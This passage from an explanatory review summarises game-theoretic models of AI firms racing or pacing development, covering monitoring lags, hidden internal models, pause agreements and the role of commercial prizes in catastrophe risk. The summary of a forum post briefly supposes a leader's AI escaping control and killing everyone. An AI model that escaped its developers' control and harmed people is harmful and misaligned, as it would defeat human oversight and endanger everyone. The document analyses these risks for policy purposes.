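Some developers may not respond to a rival's restraint, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger. *Racing to Ruin* therefore adds a type of firm that never stops. Each rational firm is unsure whether its rival is also rational. Faster news then has two opposite effects.

In the paper's example, the technology is so dangerous that racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is again 10%. If each firm thinks there is only a 9% chance that its rival is rational, the paper's formulas give the following values for a rational firm's options, as multiples of its current yearly profit.

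| Average lag | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Wait for news, if a rational rival stops now | Stop first, if a rational rival waits for news | Race forever, as does the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

With a lag of three years, two rational firms can both stop immediately. Waiting to check whether the other has really stopped would mean years of unnecessary danger. (Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because stopping first is worth less than racing.)

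When the lag is one year, checking on a rival has a small enough downside that each firm prefers it to stopping. But if both firms wait for news, one of them has to stop first, and stopping first is still worth less than racing. So no rational firm ever stops, even though news travels three times as fast as before.

With a lag of six months, a rational rival responds soon enough that stopping first is worth the risk, so one firm can stop and the other can follow. Even so, the paper shows only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 75%. That limit would fall to about 12% if each firm thought the other 20% likely to be rational.

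When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make a race more dangerous, while a large improvement makes it safer. If trust is below a certain level, a little under 5% in this example, monitoring can't help, however fast it is. Such low levels of trust are enough only because the technology is so dangerous. In the milder example, with a hazard of 10% and a lag of one year, each firm would have to think its rival at least 50% likely to be rational before it would stop first.

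### Racing, pacing or either

A firm that can't resume development has to be very sure before it stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms stop and resume, since they can develop at any speed from zero to full and change it whenever they like. Safety research progresses at a fixed fraction of full speed, and the level it has reached is called the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The risk comes from having a system that is too capable, so it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

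In this example, the discount rate is 10% and the effects on profit are the same as before, 8% for a firm's own development and 3% for its rival's. Safety progresses at 60% of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two equally capable firms start exactly at the threshold.

If both race, their profits grow at 8 − 3 = 5% a year until a disaster happens. If both pace themselves to stay at the threshold, profits grow at 60% of that rate, or 3% a year, without any danger. Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points a year, so it is better than racing together if the hazard is above 2% a year.

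A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more than it would if both slowed down. It loses 40% of its own 8% growth, or 3.2 percentage points a year, with no offsetting gain from a slower rival. With a safety speed of g, an own effect of α and a rival effect of β, the cutoffs (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α separate three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
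|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 2.5% a year | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% a year | 11.1 | 14.3 | Pacing |

At 2.5%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. A firm that stayed at the safe speed while its rival raced would get only 9.3, and it would face the same danger because its rival's system would be above the threshold. Racing can therefore continue even though both firms dislike it and each can see exactly what the other is doing.

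Above 3.2%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with even a small lead would slow down on its own for a while, since nobody is in danger until the rival catches up and passes the threshold. Below 2%, even the threat of an all-out race can't make permanent pacing work, because racing is what both firms prefer. (With these numbers, the paper doesn't rule out more complicated arrangements with some restraint.)

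Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to pace themselves because they give up less growth by doing so. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' full speed, the cutoffs would be 1% and 1.6%. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

The model counts only the firms' lost profits from a disaster, so their preferences are a poor guide to what would be good for everyone else. At a hazard of 2.5% a year, ten years of racing carries a 22% chance of disaster, yet pacing is worth only 7% more to the firms than racing. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10%, and both firms prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society.

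### The laggard races while the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it. Once it has caught up, the two firms pace themselves together. The laggard adds no danger while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's distance from the threshold. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and so would be less willing to wait at all.

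Suppose that the leader is at the safety threshold, its lead equals two years of full-speed development, and the hazard is 2.5%. If the leader develops at 60% of full speed, the laggard catches up in five years. By the paper's formulas, slowing down is worth 13.6 to the leader, compared with 13.3 if it races and keeps its lead, so it slows down. If its lead were four years, slowing down would be worth only 13.1, and it would race permanently. The largest lead it would give up is about three years.

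In the 2013 model, a leader that can see a wide gap takes more precautions, because it will win anyway. In this model, a wide gap can make the leader race, because slowing down means losing the extra profit from being ahead. A leader at the threshold would slow down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard were above 3.2%.

Firms also have to start pacing early enough. Two equally capable firms already above the threshold can pause until safety catches up, but they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 2.5%, they pause only if the wait is less than about 16 months. If it is longer, they keep racing and accept the risk. At a hazard of 4%, they would wait up to about four years.

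### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that both firms always see each other's capabilities. AI companies, however, use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, during which a new capability is hidden and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival will race in response, but it can't undo the lead the first firm has built.

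The longest lag at which pacing still works depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 15 months at a hazard of 2.1%, 7.5 years at 2.5% and 24 years at 3%. At 3.2% or more, pacing works however long the lag. By these figures, a model that stays hidden for a few months would matter only if racing and pacing were almost equally attractive.

Rates of 8% and 3%, however, are modest for a technology race. Suppose a firm's own progress raised its profit at a rate of 80% a year and its rival's lowered it at 75%. When both advance together, their profits still grow at 5% a year, so the values of racing together and pacing together don't change. But a lead is far more valuable, and at a hazard of 2.5% the longest tolerable lag falls from 7.5 years to just under three months. If customers mostly choose the best model available, a few months of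 secrecy could prevent pacing.

### Why these models favour openness

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers find that firms can usually restrain themselves more easily when they can observe each other better, while Armstrong and colleagues often found the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when everyone in a race chooses only once, there is no problem of observing rivals' actions or coordinating over time. A developer in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model can use information about its rival only to work out how much safety it has to give up. Firms in the 2026 models can also use it to respond to what a rival does, holding back while the rival holds back and racing if it speeds up.

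The two approaches differ most sharply on ties. In the 2013 model, two developers with an enmity of 1 drop every precaution if they know they are equally capable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms tied at the safety threshold can pace themselves forever, because a firm that moves ahead gains only a little extra profit before its rival responds.

This depends on the race having no finishing line. If the first firm to reach some level of capability gained a permanent and overwhelming advantage, a firm one step away would have no later response to fear, and the 2013 reasoning would apply again to that last step. Openness would then be most useful early in a race, and only if firms didn't expect the final step to undo their earlier restraint.

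The models also differ in what developers know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which developers know each other's fixed capabilities at a single moment with races in which they don't. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms start with no private information about their capabilities, and ask how soon each learns what the other has done since. Publishing a single set of test scores would reveal developers' capabilities at that moment but little about what they do afterward.

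The firms' choices determine capability in these models, but the firms can't invest in safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate that they can't change, and *Racing to Ruin* has no safety research. Hold-up therefore can't arise, because firms have no safety investment to withhold. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes pacing easier, which gives both firms a reason to want more of it, but the model can't show whether either would pay for it.

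### Should the laggard pause first?

A forum post, *pause from behind losing heroically*, proposes that the laggard in a race to build superintelligence should pause first. In its simple model, the developer that finishes first either takes control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. A longer pause before the finish makes losing control less likely. If the laggard is going to lose anyway, it would rather lose to a developer that has had time to be careful, so it stops and proves to the leader that it has stopped. The leader no longer has to hurry and can then pause as well.

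The argument requires that the laggard have practically no chance of winning and little to gain from coming second. The laggard must also prefer the leader's victory to a takeover by AI, which it may not if it considers the leader evil. The leader must be able to check that the laggard has really paused, be confident of staying ahead if the laggard starts again, and be willing to give up some time to reduce risk. With more than two developers, all except the leader would have to pause.

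The 2013 model supports the basic idea when enmity is below 1, since a laggard that commits to full safety can let the leader be safe too, but the worked case from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not. At a hazard of 2.5%, if the laggard stopped for good, the leader would get 22.2 from racing on alone and 19.2 from staying at the safe speed. It would therefore race on, though it would slow down if the laggard were less than three years behind and still trying to catch up. The post's leader wants only to win, so it gains nothing from speed once its rival can't catch up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns more from every advance, whether or not anyone is chasing it.

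It is also hard to convince the laggard that its position is hopeless. The post's author notes that honest efforts to persuade developers that the conditions hold may look the same as lies, so the evidence would have to be hard to fake. In May 2026, the author added that they mostly no longer agreed with the argument, because AI progress might not be smooth enough for such a pause to work and a short pause would probably not allow enough time to solve the safety problem.

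*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries, focusing on the leader's confidence that it can stay ahead. The follower could secretly continue its work while the leader pauses. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the leader needs a lead of at least 11.6 months for the pause to be supportable at the start. The minimum lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half as much computing power, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

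A pause that works at first may not last. In one version, a cheating follower would need 9.1 months to catch up at the start of a planned 36-month pause, and the countries can still support the pause at the month 8 review but not at any later one. A wide gap between the leader and the follower therefore protects an agreement against secret cheating, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can make the leader unwilling to slow down.

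### How much of the race comes from the prize?

A firm may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because others bear part of the danger it creates. Gan tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main example starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing labs take 18 months to get through this period and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

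A month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard. Gan calculates how large this reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. For N labs it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points.

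Under the best rule that set the same research share for every lab, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25 points, which offsets discounting. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this adds 0.5 points to the reduction it requires. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one cause or both.

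| Labs' situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if each lab already counts all the hazard it adds. The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which one Gan removes first. The two shares average 65%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

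These sizes are illustrative. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and then chooses the value of κ that makes them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality alone can't explain such fast racing, so the contest has to account for the rest. As Gan acknowledges, this largely fixes the contest's share of the 8.3 points in advance. The labs also earn nothing from customers until the period ends, which may be why they would cut capability research almost to zero under a common rule.

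In Gan's model, labs choose constant research shares and can't react to each other's progress, so in this respect it is closer to the 2013 model than to Fudenberg and Koh's. It still supports openness in the ideal case where labs publish every capability finding immediately. Immediate publication ends the contest and also removes the hazard externality, because each lab's research then advances every other lab and each has to weigh the whole danger it adds to. The labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. A delay before publication would bring back part of the contest.

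If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

Each lab in the main example devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, so this model can't produce hold-up either. Gan does show how racing might reduce the benefits of requiring every lab to devote more. When labs must use 25% of their computing power for safety, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, whereas the same safety requirement would bring it down to 4% under a common rule on speed.
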